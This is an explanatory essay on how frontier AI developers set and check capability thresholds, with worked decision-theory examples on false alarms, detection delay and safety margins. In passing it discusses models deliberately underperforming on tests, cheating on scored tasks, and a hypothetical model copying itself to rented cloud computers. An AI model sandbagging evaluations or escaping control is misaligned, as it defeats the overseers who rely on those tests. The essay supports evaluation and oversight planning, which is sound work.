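The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used a rule-out design, in which a model needed stronger safeguards unless its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2026 when it announced that it could not rule out hacking capabilities at the Critical level, the higher of the two levels in its framework, based on test results and expert assessments.

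The two designs also create different incentives. Under a rule-in design, a developer that tests less is less likely to find anything that would oblige it to act. Under a rule-out design, the developer needs a test good enough to convince people that the model is safe, but it may be tempted to put little effort into drawing out the model's full ability, because it wants the model to fail. Anthropic's 2024 policy therefore required its testers to match the effort expected of a real adversary.

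### What saturation does to each design

A rule-out design needs tests that harmless models fail, and saturation takes these away.

In a hypothetical example, one model in 100 is dangerous, and every dangerous model passes a certain test. While the test is hard, 20% of harmless models also pass it. Out of 10,000 models, 100 dangerous ones and 1,980 harmless ones would pass, so a model that passed would have a 4.8% chance of being dangerous. The other 7,920 would fail, and the developer could release them without extra safeguards.

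A few years later the test is nearly saturated, and 95% of harmless models pass it. A model that passes now has a 1.05% chance of being dangerous, barely above the 1% chance before the test. The rule still requires the developer to apply safeguards to every model that passes, which is now almost all of them. Once every model passes, the rule-out design always triggers, whether or not the model is dangerous.

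A rule-in design based on the same test has the opposite fault. If almost every harmless model passes, a pass can't show that a model is dangerous, so the safeguards never apply. In both cases, whether safeguards apply depends on which design was chosen rather than on the model.

Anthropic came close to this point in early 2026. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a sensible replacement for a threshold that every new model would trigger, provided the developer can practicably repeat the required step each time, as it can with writing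 a report but not with halting a release.

### The developers' thresholds for AI research automation

The leading developers define this danger mainly by how fast AI progresses, because they worry that automated research would make capabilities grow faster than people could manage.

Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, its threshold can be crossed in two ways. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared with the rate without significant help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem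 likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power in a year and get three times as much out of it, a ninefold improvement in all. At double the rate, they would make two years' improvement in one year, which is nine times nine, or 81-fold.

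The July version also clarified how the threshold applies when AI only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools restore it. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold because overall progress is no faster than before. It now requires the new rate to be double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly, measured over at least three generations of models. Anthropic intends the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, but admits that it has been hard to put into practice.

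The words "or expect" let the threshold give some advance warning. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an Anthropic filing of 10 November stating that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had stated in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns where the company's research is heading, while the documentation concerns a single existing model.

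OpenAI's threshold requires a larger acceleration. Under its April 2025 framework, one sign of Critical self-improvement ability is that a model brings about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and that this pace continues for "several months". OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

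Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model reaches the threshold if people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The framework gives no number for this acceleration. The threshold is a rule-in design, since the acceleration must already have happened.

The online essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the five-times line comes too late, because about three years of progress could accumulate before it triggers anything. That estimate depends on what "several months" means. Seven months at five times the normal rate would bring 35 months of progress, close to the essay's estimate, while three months would bring 15. The essay also objects that OpenAI never defines a generational improvement, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in which GPT-5.5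 had no outside evaluators.

The essay instead proposes halting development when a model's 50% time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. This threshold has the advantage of being a definite number, but METR's figures are least certain for the longest tasks. At the pace Faisal reported in November 2026, the best models' time horizon would grow from a working week to two working months in about 11 months, and METR would need a good supply of two-month tasks by then.

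### A common line at five times the trend

Because the three thresholds differ, an outsider can't easily tell whether one company is being more cautious than another. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a minimum standard that all three companies could accept. Its threshold is AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

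They chose five times the normal rate because they regard it as the least demanding line that the companies have already accepted in some form. OpenAI names that figure, and Google DeepMind's wording is loose enough to fit. Anthropic's doubling fits if the thresholds are compared by the extra progress each allows. A year at twice the normal rate brings two years of progress, and three months at five times the normal rate brings 15 months, so each adds one year. This equivalence assumes that OpenAI's "several months" means three and that both companies have the same baseline.

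Checking the line takes three steps. An auditor first needs a measure of progress. Anterola and colleagues prefer Epoch AI's benchmark index to METR's time horizon, which is nearly saturated. The index can keep working as long as some of its benchmarks stay difficult, and Epoch can add new ones.

The auditor next calculates the company's normal rate of progress from a fixed past period. If the period moved forward to include recent years, the baseline would rise along with the acceleration, and the company might never appear to exceed it.

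Finally, the auditor compares a new model with an earlier one from the same company:

rate = (new score − earlier score) / time between the two releases

The company has crossed the threshold if this rate is at least five times the baseline and the two releases are at least three months apart. If the company releases models more often than that, the auditor uses an earlier model for the comparison.

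### The calculation for Claude Mythos

Anterola and colleagues tried the method on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described on 7 April 2026. Mythos scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. The previous leading Claude model, Opus 4.6, had come out only 61 days earlier, so they compared Mythos with Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Their baseline was the change from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

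| Comparison | Change in score | Days between releases | Points a year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.36 | 1 |
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.58 | 2.66 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview (less than three months) | 152 to 161 | 61 | 53.85 | 3.29 |

Scores for Anthropic's models rose by 16 points in both the baseline period and the run-up to Mythos. The rise took 357 days in the baseline period and 134 days in the run-up, which gives the main result, a 2.66-fold increase in the rate of progress.

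Mythos would have scored about 157 at twice the baseline rate and about 175 at five times that rate. Its actual score of 161 is therefore above a threshold set at twice the baseline rate and well below one set at five times. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a published document, so the figures are slightly imprecise. But even if all four scores in the main comparison were off by one point, in whichever direction changed the result most, the rate would still be between about 2.1 and 3.4 times the baseline, above the first threshold and below the second.

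The choice of baseline matters more. Anterola and colleagues recommend fitting a trend to a company's scores over time, but their example fits it to only two models' scores. Anthropic's index also uses different benchmarks from Epoch's, so an outsider can't check the result against Epoch's public scores.

A rate above two also does not mean that Mythos crossed Anthropic's own threshold. The 134 days brought 357 days' worth of progress, or 223 extra days, well short of the extra year that Anterola and colleagues used to equate the two companies' thresholds. At the same rate, Anthropic would have needed about 220 days to gain a full extra year. Anthropic's wording allows it to act on the progress it expects, without waiting for the year to pass.

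The index also doesn't identify what caused the acceleration. The same 16 points could come from AI doing more of the research, from a larger training run or from new staff. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on AI research benchmarks also rose unusually fast, and whether the company sharply increased its use of computing power at the same time. Some of the necessary data may become available, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI and how companies divide their computing power. It also gives a first set of figures from inside Anthropic.

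Anterola and colleagues also suggest that the cause of faster progress may not always matter. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare for cyberattacks or biological misuse, even if people did all the research. This is a good reason to respond to speed itself, but a company that did so would no longer have a threshold specific to AI research automation. A hardware purchase that speeds up progress could trigger safeguards designed for models that do their own research.

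The method also detects acceleration late. Anthropic made the progress that led to Mythos before it had Mythos to help with research, so any acceleration Mythos caused would appear only in its successors. A company could also lower its measured rate by delaying a release, because the calculation uses public release dates. Anterola and colleagues note that outside auditors might then need to examine models inside the company.

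### How testing effort affects the delay

Even a well-worded threshold requires someone to notice when an AI system crosses it. Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of how long this takes. They place danger on a single scale and assume that it rises as AI improves. In their model, evaluators run tests aimed at different points on the scale and estimate a system's danger as the highest level at which a test detects something.

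Let k be the sensitivity of the tests, meaning how likely they are to detect danger per unit of the scale. If sensitivity is constant and a model's true danger is a distance d above the threshold, the chance that nobody has noticed the crossing is:

P(missed) = e^(−k × d)

A test can show that a model has crossed the threshold only if its difficulty is above the threshold and below the model's true level. Passing a test below that range doesn't show that the model has crossed, and the model fails tests above it.

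In one illustration, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, rises by one unit per time step, and crosses the threshold at 5. Strong testing, with a sensitivity of k = 2, detects the crossing after half a step on average. Weak testing, with k = 0.5, takes about one and a half steps on average when it detects the crossing at all. It has about an 8% chance, e^(−2.5), of still missing the crossing when danger reaches 10. Quadrupling the sensitivity therefore cuts the average delay in detected cases to about a third.

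The results are much worse if evaluators stop building harder tests. Suppose sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The strong programme then has one unit of good testing and four units of poor testing beyond the threshold, which gives it a 9% chance of missing the crossing. The weak programme's chance of missing it rises to about 41%. If the threshold is in the poorly tested range, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

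METR's task suite was in a similar position by May 2026. It had some tasks longer than a tripwire set at 10 hours, but none longer than one set at 40 hours.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the testing budget between tests at and above the threshold and tests slightly beyond current models. Evaluators who test only at and above the threshold would see little of the trend leading up to it and could be unprepared when a model reached it. Underestimates build up over time if they test only slightly beyond current models. Bova and colleagues also warn that competing developers may invest heavily in tests at first and then cut back to release models sooner. The estimates would then remain accurate for a while before falling behind quickly, just after people had learned to trust them.

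Nobody knows the value of k for any real test. Bova and colleagues considered published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research but could not translate them into sensitivities. Their calculations also exclude false alarms. A model that deliberately underperformed would make the tests less sensitive where sensitivity matters most. Developers can therefore use the results as a guide to how testing effort and delay are related, but not to calculate how many months of warning they have.

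### Monitoring and adapting instead of relying on one line

A single threshold requires people to agree on where the line is and whether a model has crossed it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of climate negotiations to point out that disagreement about either can block action. It recommends methods from decision making under deep uncertainty, a field that helps planners choose when experts can't agree on the probabilities.

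Governments usually take a "predict-then-act" approach, ranking threats by likelihood and impact and preparing for those at the top. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which occurred with Covid-19. Under the alternative, "monitor-and-adapt", planners choose measures that would help in many possible futures, add cheap protection against the worst ones, and revisit the plan whenever conditions reach a signpost they agreed on earlier. US defence planners and Dutch flood planners already work this way.

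Planners might imagine that an unreleased AI model has copied itself to rented cloud computers. They can ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and who would have the legal power to shut the computers down. The exercise could show that nobody has the power to act, and it requires neither an autonomy score nor an estimate of how likely the event is.

A developer could use signposts too. As a hypothetical example, it might track its models' time horizons, the number of unauthorised actions its filters block, and the share of its research that agents carry out. A rise in blocked actions could lead it to review how quickly staff can shut agents down, while a longer time horizon could lead it to review which systems agents can reach. Because no single measure would decide everything, a mistake in one would do less damage. But a developer that promises only a review can hold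 one and change nothing. An if-then commitment fixes the response in advance, so outsiders can more easily see whether the developer has kept it.

The two approaches can work together. Mengesha and colleagues argue that if-then commitments partly avoid the need for prediction, since they settle who will do what without a forecast of when. But governments still need the authority, staff and expertise in place before a model crosses a threshold. In a pilot study, they rated how useful various government capabilities would be in different AI crises. The ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried, so it may be useful for a government to build these before deciding how much risk to accept. They treat the ranking as tentative because the study covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings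 for each. In some of the loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government that lacked any one of them might be unable to respond even if the warning came in time.

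## How cautious a threshold should be when the measure is unproven

A tripwire with a low threshold will interrupt work on many harmless models, while one with a high threshold may let a dangerous model through. Doctors face a similar choice when deciding whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. Medical researchers worked out a rule for that decision, and it needs only a little algebra.

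### The cost-ratio rule

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. C is the cost of a false alarm, such as the sales lost by delaying a harmless product. L is the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that acting would have prevented. A developer that acts pays C only if the model is harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C. A developer that does nothing has an expected loss of p × L. Acting is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

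p > C / (C + L)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability that a model is harmful exceeds 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The developer should therefore act even on a model that is 85% likely to be harmless, because it has a 15% chance of being harmful.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit the medical version to Pauker and Kassirer and write it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who isn't. Substituting L for B and C for H makes the two formulas identical.

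C and L both have to be net costs. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives sample costs of 95 for missing a disease, 15 for treating it, 5 for treating a healthy person and 0 for correctly not treating someone. Treatment doesn't remove the whole cost of the disease, so L is 95 − 15, or 80. C is 5 − 0, or 5, which makes the cut-off 5/85, or 5.9%. For the same reason, a weak safeguard needs stronger evidence than an effective one. If a safeguard that prevents all the harm has an L of 20 times C, the cut-off is 4.8%. For a safeguard with the same C that prevents half the harm, the cut-off is 9.1%.

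Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors against counting the same uncertainty twice when a disease is defined by the event that treatment is meant to prevent. An AI developer could make a similar mistake. Suppose 5% of models can copy themselves to outside computers, and one in 100 of those would cause a disaster 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, whose harm is C. The developer can set p at 5%, the chance that a model has the ability, and L at 100C, the average harm from a model that has it. It can also set p at 0.05%, the chance of the disaster, and L at 10,000C. Either way, it should act. If it combines 0.05% with 100C, it counts the one-in-100 chance twice and will wrongly do nothing.

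### A worked example

If 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a model picked at random has a 5% chance of being dangerous before testing. A test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones would flag 40 dangerous models and 190 safe ones, so a flagged model would have a 40 in 230 chance of being dangerous, or about 17%. Of the 770 models the test doesn't flag, 10 would be dangerous, or about 1.3%.

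The result should change what the developer does only if the cut-off lies between 1.3% and 17%. The table shows the total losses across all 1,000 models for three different values of the loss per miss.

| Cost of a miss | Cut-off | Never act | Act only after an alarm | Always act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3C | 25% | 150C | 220C | 950C |
| 20C | 4.8% | 1,000C | 390C | 950C |
| 100C | 1.0% | 5,000C | 1,190C | 950C |

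The test is useful when a miss is between 4.75 and 76 times as harmful as a false alarm. At 20 times, following the test is far better than ignoring it. At 100 times, the developer does best by acting on every model, because even a model that sets off no alarm poses enough risk to justify action. At three times, the developer should never act.

In the middle row, the 5% starting probability is already above the 4.8% cut-off, so a developer with no test should act on every model. The test helps by letting the developer leave 770 of them alone. In doing so, the developer relies on the absence of an alarm, which is less trustworthy when elicitation is weak.

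*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes the same choice in terms of the starting probability. Doctors should withhold treatment below one threshold, treat without testing above another, and test only in between. If the imaginary test causes no loss and a miss causes a loss of 20C, the thresholds are 1.2% and 16.7%. An expensive or slow test would narrow the range between them.

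The cut-off also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a miss causes society a loss of 100C, but the developer bears only a twentieth of it. If the developer considers only its own losses, it will treat the miss as a loss of 5C. Its cut-off will then rise from 1% to 17%, though it may still believe it is being careful.

### When nobody knows the error rates

The 80% and 20% figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any autonomy measure. A developer can still try a range of values and see whether its decision changes. The next table keeps the 5% starting probability.

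| Dangerous models that set off the alarm | Safe models that set off the alarm | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after no alarm | Cost ratios (L/C) at which the test matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 33% | 0.3% | 2 to 342 |
| 80% | 20% | 17% | 1.3% | 4.75 to 76 |
| 50% | 20% | 12% | 3.2% | 7.6 to 30 |
| 50% | 40% | 6% | 4.2% | 15 to 23 |
| 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% | None |

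At a cost ratio of 20, the first four rows all lead to acting only after an alarm. Even the poor test in the fourth row is good enough, because the starting probability is so close to the cut-off that a little evidence can move it to either side. The last row is a test with no connection to danger, such as the length of a model's name, and it is not useful at any cost ratio.

At a cost ratio of 50, the decision differs between rows. If 20% of safe models set off the alarm, the developer should rely on the test when it catches more than about 70% of dangerous models. If it catches fewer, a model that sets off no alarm is still too risky, and the developer should act on every model. So the developer needs to know which side of 70% the test is on, but not its precise error rate.

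A developer that doesn't know how many models its test misses can use its average estimate. The expected loss rises in a straight line as the test misses more models, so a test that is equally likely to catch 60% or 90% of them has the same expected loss as one that certainly catches 75%. Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* that someone who cares only about the average result should choose the option with the best expected result, however uncertain it is. The uncertainty should determine whether to do more research.

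This advice depends on an honest estimate of the average. Sadatsafavi and colleagues could calculate theirs from the records of 500 heart attack patients, but a developer would have to use judgement and may benefit from a particular answer. The average also gives every miss equal weight. A model that deliberately underperforms would be harder to catch and more dangerous than most, so a developer that worries about this should set L higher.

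### What validation would be worth

The heart attack study compared giving aggressive treatment to everyone with giving it only to patients whom a statistical model rated as high-risk. Using the model looked slightly better, but there was a 24% chance that treating everyone was the best policy. Sadatsafavi and colleagues estimated that removing this uncertainty would be worth about 400 extra correctly treated patients a year across the United States, or 19,600 fewer unnecessary treatments.

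For the imaginary AI test, suppose a miss costs 50C, 20% of safe models set off the alarm, and the test is equally likely to catch 95% or only 50% of dangerous models. Across 1,000 models, relying on the test would cost 315C if it catches 95% and 1,440C if it catches 50%, or about 878C on average. Acting on every model would cost 950C, so the developer should rely on the test for now.

If a validation study then showed the test was bad, the developer would switch to acting on everything. Its losses would be 315C or 950C, averaging about 633C. Perfect validation would therefore save about 245C, or roughly a quarter of the cost of one false alarm per model. A developer that assessed ten models a year should be willing to pay up to about 2.5C a year for it, and less for a real study, which would leave some doubt.

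With the same uncertainty about the test, validation would be worth nothing if the harm from a miss were 20C, because the developer should rely on the test whether it is good or bad. It would also be worth nothing at 400C, because the developer should then act on every model either way. People who believe a miss would be vastly worse than a false alarm therefore have less reason to wait for validation than people who think the two are closer.

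Medicine also has the advantage of scale. More than 800,000 heart attacks occur in the United States each year, so a tiny improvement in each decision adds up. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation*, found that a study's value kept growing as its sample increased to about 4,000 patients. Leading AI developers together release perhaps a few dozen models a year, and hardly any have outcome data. They cannot run a study of that size on whole models, but they can run one on individual agent attempts, as in the randomised filter experiment described earlier.

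### A safety margin based on lead time

An early-warning threshold has to leave enough time to prepare. Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and needs six months to put safeguards in place. In the worst case, its best model crosses the threshold the day after a test, the next test detects this three months later, and the safeguards are ready six months after that.

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reported, it doubles two and a half times in those nine months and grows by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7. The general formula is:

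safety margin = 2^((time between tests + time to prepare) / doubling time)

If a horizon of 100 hours were dangerous (an invented figure), the line would have to be at about 18 hours.

The margin depends heavily on how quickly the developer can respond. It would fall to 2.2 if the safeguards took one month to prepare, and rise to 18 if they took a year. Monthly testing would reduce it to 3.8. With a doubling time of seven months, near the slower long-run rate, the original schedule would need a margin of only 2.4.

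These figures assume that the first test after the crossing detects it. If it doesn't, the formula should also include the detection delay that Bova and colleagues modelled. If each round has an 80% chance of detecting the crossing, there is a 20% chance of losing another three months. Allowing for one missed round brings the total to 12 months and the margin to about 10.

Measurement error widens the margin further. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was about five times its central estimate. To guard against an error that large, a developer would multiply the margin of 5.7 by 5 and set its threshold at about 1/28 of the dangerous level, or about three and a half hours in the 100-hour example. The best models passed that point in 2025. A threshold that low no longer distinguishes between new models, so the developer might as well start preparing the safeguards now.

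The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps in their evaluations, according to *EU's general purpose AI code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The lead-time formula is one way to set that margin, but it protects only against steady growth. A new arrangement of tools that suddenly raises a model's scores, as in the GPT-4 Turbo hacking test, could use up the whole margin.

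### Which end of the interval to use

When a result comes with an uncertainty interval, a developer can act as soon as the upper end reaches the threshold or wait until the lower end does. Anterola and colleagues use the lower end for hacking. They propose testing models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. A model crosses their lowest threshold when the lower end of the interval for its rate of complete break-ins is above zero. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all ten attempts, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten, and Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten.

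A single lucky run can still decide the result under this rule, even though Anterola and colleagues chose it to prevent that. With the type of interval they specify, the lower end is above zero as soon as a model succeeds once. For one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.3%. However, a genuine success does prove that the model is capable of succeeding.

A record with no successes is much less informative. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, so Opus 4.6 could have had about the same ability as GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues note that success rises with the computing budget and that they have seen no plateau, so they want to fix the budget in advance.

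The cost ratio can also help a developer choose which end of the interval to compare with the threshold. If the response is to halt a release, waiting until the bottom of the interval reaches the threshold avoids many expensive mistakes. If the response is to run more tests or tighten an agent's permissions, a mistake does less harm, so the developer can act when the top of the interval reaches the threshold.

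### Lower thresholds for cheap and reversible responses

A developer can choose responses between doing nothing and stopping everything. Each response has its own drawbacks and benefits, so each has its own cut-off. The units in the table are invented, and each row shows only what that response adds to the ones above it.

| Response | Cost if the model is safe | Harm prevented if it is dangerous | Cut-off | After an alarm (17%) | After no alarm (1.3%) |
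|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the result to leadership and outside evaluators | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% | Act | Act |
| Cut agents' internet access during tests | 1 | 100 | 1.0% | Act | Act |
| Delay the release for more testing | 20 | 400 | 4.8% | Act | Don't act |
| Stop training | 300 | 1,000 | 23% | Don't act | Don't act |

The same evidence justifies some responses and not others. Stopping training prevents the most harm in this example, but an alarm from a mediocre test doesn't justify it. Reporting the result and cutting internet access are worthwhile even without an alarm, so the developer should make them routine.

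*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a similar arrangement for a hypothetical US government programme to build advanced AI. Technical staff would have to report a capability well before it reached the level that would pause development. Hastings-Woodhouse would set the reporting thresholds very conservatively until the science of testing matures. This is sensible as long as someone reads the reports, but people may soon stop paying attention if every model triggers one.

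Another reason to set a lower threshold for a reversible response is that the developer can end it early if it proves unnecessary. Suppose a pause does one unit of harm a week, and pausing a dangerous model prevents a net 100 units of harm. If the developer has to commit to a full year, a false alarm does 52 units of harm, and a pause is justified only when the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 34%. If a better test can settle the question in four weeks, and the developer will resume work when the model passes, a false alarm does only four units of harm and the cut-off falls to under 4%.

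A temporary pause works only if the developer can resume afterward. The pause may set the developer back by more than the time it lasts if staff leave, customers sign contracts with a rival, or a permit expires. Safeguards also tend to stay in place because nobody wants to be responsible for removing them. A temporary response should therefore have an end date and a test that, if passed, would justify lifting it.

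### Values in the decision to accept evidence

Under the cost-ratio rule, scientists estimate p and someone else sets C and L. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether these two jobs can be separated.

Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. In a 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner argued that the strength required depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

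Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. An evaluator following this advice might report, say, a 17% chance that a model is dangerous, but would never declare it safe or unsafe. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that settling on a probability is itself a decision to accept that figure as correct.

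Heather Douglas made the problem more concrete in 2000 by looking at studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about how many showed tumours. A scientist who counts borderline slides as cancerous will raise more false alarms, while one who counts them as healthy will miss more tumours. Scientists make this choice before they calculate a probability, so reporting the probability doesn't avoid it.

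Autonomy evaluators have to choose how to score cheating. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose more than twentyfold when cheating counted as success instead of failure, and any probability of danger based on the score would also depend on that choice. METR published both figures, so readers could see how much the choice mattered.

In later work, Douglas accepts using values to decide how much evidence is enough, but not using them as evidence. An evaluator may reasonably say that missing a real danger would be so harmful that even weak signs of it justify a response. But it is dishonest to report those signs as strong to bring about a better policy.

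### Opposed views of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental laws and treaties, is usually that a lack of scientific certainty is not a good reason to delay protection against serious harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher of science Daniel Steel disagree about whether it can guide decisions.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that a strong version of the precautionary principle is paralysing, because every option carries risks. Suppose a government forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe. It would have to forbid releasing a powerful AI model, which might attack computer networks. It would also have to forbid the ban, because without the model, defenders might fail to find a flaw that lets someone else attack the same networks. Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives clear advice only because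 they notice some risks and overlook others.

Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a properly stated precautionary principle has three parts: a harm to avoid, a standard of evidence that the harm might occur, and a precaution to take. It must also be applied consistently, so the same standard of evidence must not count equally against the precaution. If several precautions pass this test, people should choose the one with the fewest harmful side effects.

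The consistency test gives different results for different AI policies. Suppose the standard of evidence is a plausible mechanism supported by at least one real incident. After the events of 2026, giving agents internet access during hacking tests meets that standard as a source of serious harm. No comparable incident suggests that cutting off their access during a test would cause a catastrophe, so the precaution passes the test. A permanent ban on publishing model weights is harder to justify by this test, because Narayanan and Kapoor describe plausible ways it could increase risk, with precedents such as the restrictions on encryption.

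Steel rebuts the claim that the principle forbids everything, but people still have to choose a standard of evidence. A very low standard brings back the paralysis Sunstein describes, and a very high one is hard to distinguish from waiting for proof. The cost-ratio rule avoids this problem if the probabilities are available. When nobody can assign probabilities to a catastrophe, Sunstein himself favours special precautions against it, provided that people consider their costs and any new risks they create. For the cheap and reversible steps in the table, the two positions lead to much the same policy.

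### Keeping options open

In a 1974 paper, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered decisions that cannot be undone, such as developing a piece of wilderness. People may later learn more about what the land is worth, and building now removes the chance to use that knowledge. Keeping that chance has value even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call this option value, or more specifically quasi-option value.

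Publishing a model's weights is similarly hard to undo, since nobody can recall the copies. Suppose publication brings a benefit of 10 if the model is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 5%. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, so it looks worthwhile. Now suppose a three-month test would establish whether the model is dangerous but would reduce the benefit to 9. The developer would publish only if the model proved safe, so waiting would have an expected value of 0.95 × 9, or 8.55, almost twice that of publishing now.

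If the developer learned nothing in the three months, it would publish anyway and expect only 3.55. Option value comes from learning, so the case for keeping options open depends on how good the plan for learning is. A pause that doesn't lead to better tests, monitoring or safeguards has a downside but no option value.

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. A patient may die waiting for a delayed AI-designed medicine, and a developer that falls behind a less careful rival may not catch up. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the rivalry between countries and still recommends keeping the option to abandon rapid development if it cannot be done safely, because an uncontrolled AI would be dangerous whoever built it. That is a good reason to prepare for a pause, including by planning the diplomacy, but it leaves open how much evidence should trigger one.

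### The objection that the probabilities are too unreliable

All these calculations need a starting probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can provide a reliable one for an AI catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, cites a late-2022 forecasting tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among specialist forecasters. The high end of the experts' estimates was at least 100 times the low end of the forecasters'.

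A good track record doesn't show whose estimates of rare dangers to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare dangers enormously for a whole career and still look like an excellent forecaster.

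They also object on grounds of legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation that reasonable people can accept, and a forecaster's opinion doesn't meet that standard. On this view, people who want the restriction must justify their estimate of the risk, without requiring opponents to prove that the risk is low.

A hundredfold disagreement about the starting probability makes the cost-ratio rule much less useful. With the imaginary 80% and 20% test and a miss that costs 20C, the rule favors relying on the test for any starting probability from 1.2% to 16.7%, about a fourteenfold range. The competing estimates could fall below, within or above that range, and so could support doing nothing, relying on the test or acting on every model.

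But for most of its decisions, a developer needs to know the chance that a particular model will, for example, break into outside computers during a test, rather than the probability of extinction. Such break-ins have happened, and developers can count how often they do. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, and they don't object to companies using extinction forecasts in their private decisions. Their argument is much stronger against laws that would restrict everyone based on an extinction estimate than against a developer limiting its own agents.

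A reader's comment asked whether the essay's preferred policies, which would help even if the risk were negligible, should also help if the risk is high. Reporting and access controls can help in both cases, but some dangers might call for a response that would be wasteful if the risk were negligible. Choosing whether to use such a response would again depend on the risk estimate.

Planners can also use rules that need no probabilities, several of which Mengesha and colleagues describe. A "no-regret" rule selects capabilities that are useful whatever happens and never backfire. A "minimax" rule selects those that have no substitute, so that no single gap ruins the response, and an insurance rule covers only the worst cases. In their pilot, mobilising institutions did well under most rules, but under a rule that counted only decisive actions it qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32%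 for containing a deployed system. Planners therefore still need judgement to choose a rule.

### Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a limited role for uncertain risk estimates. A risk threshold is a direct limit on how much risk is acceptable. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set such limits, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on those.

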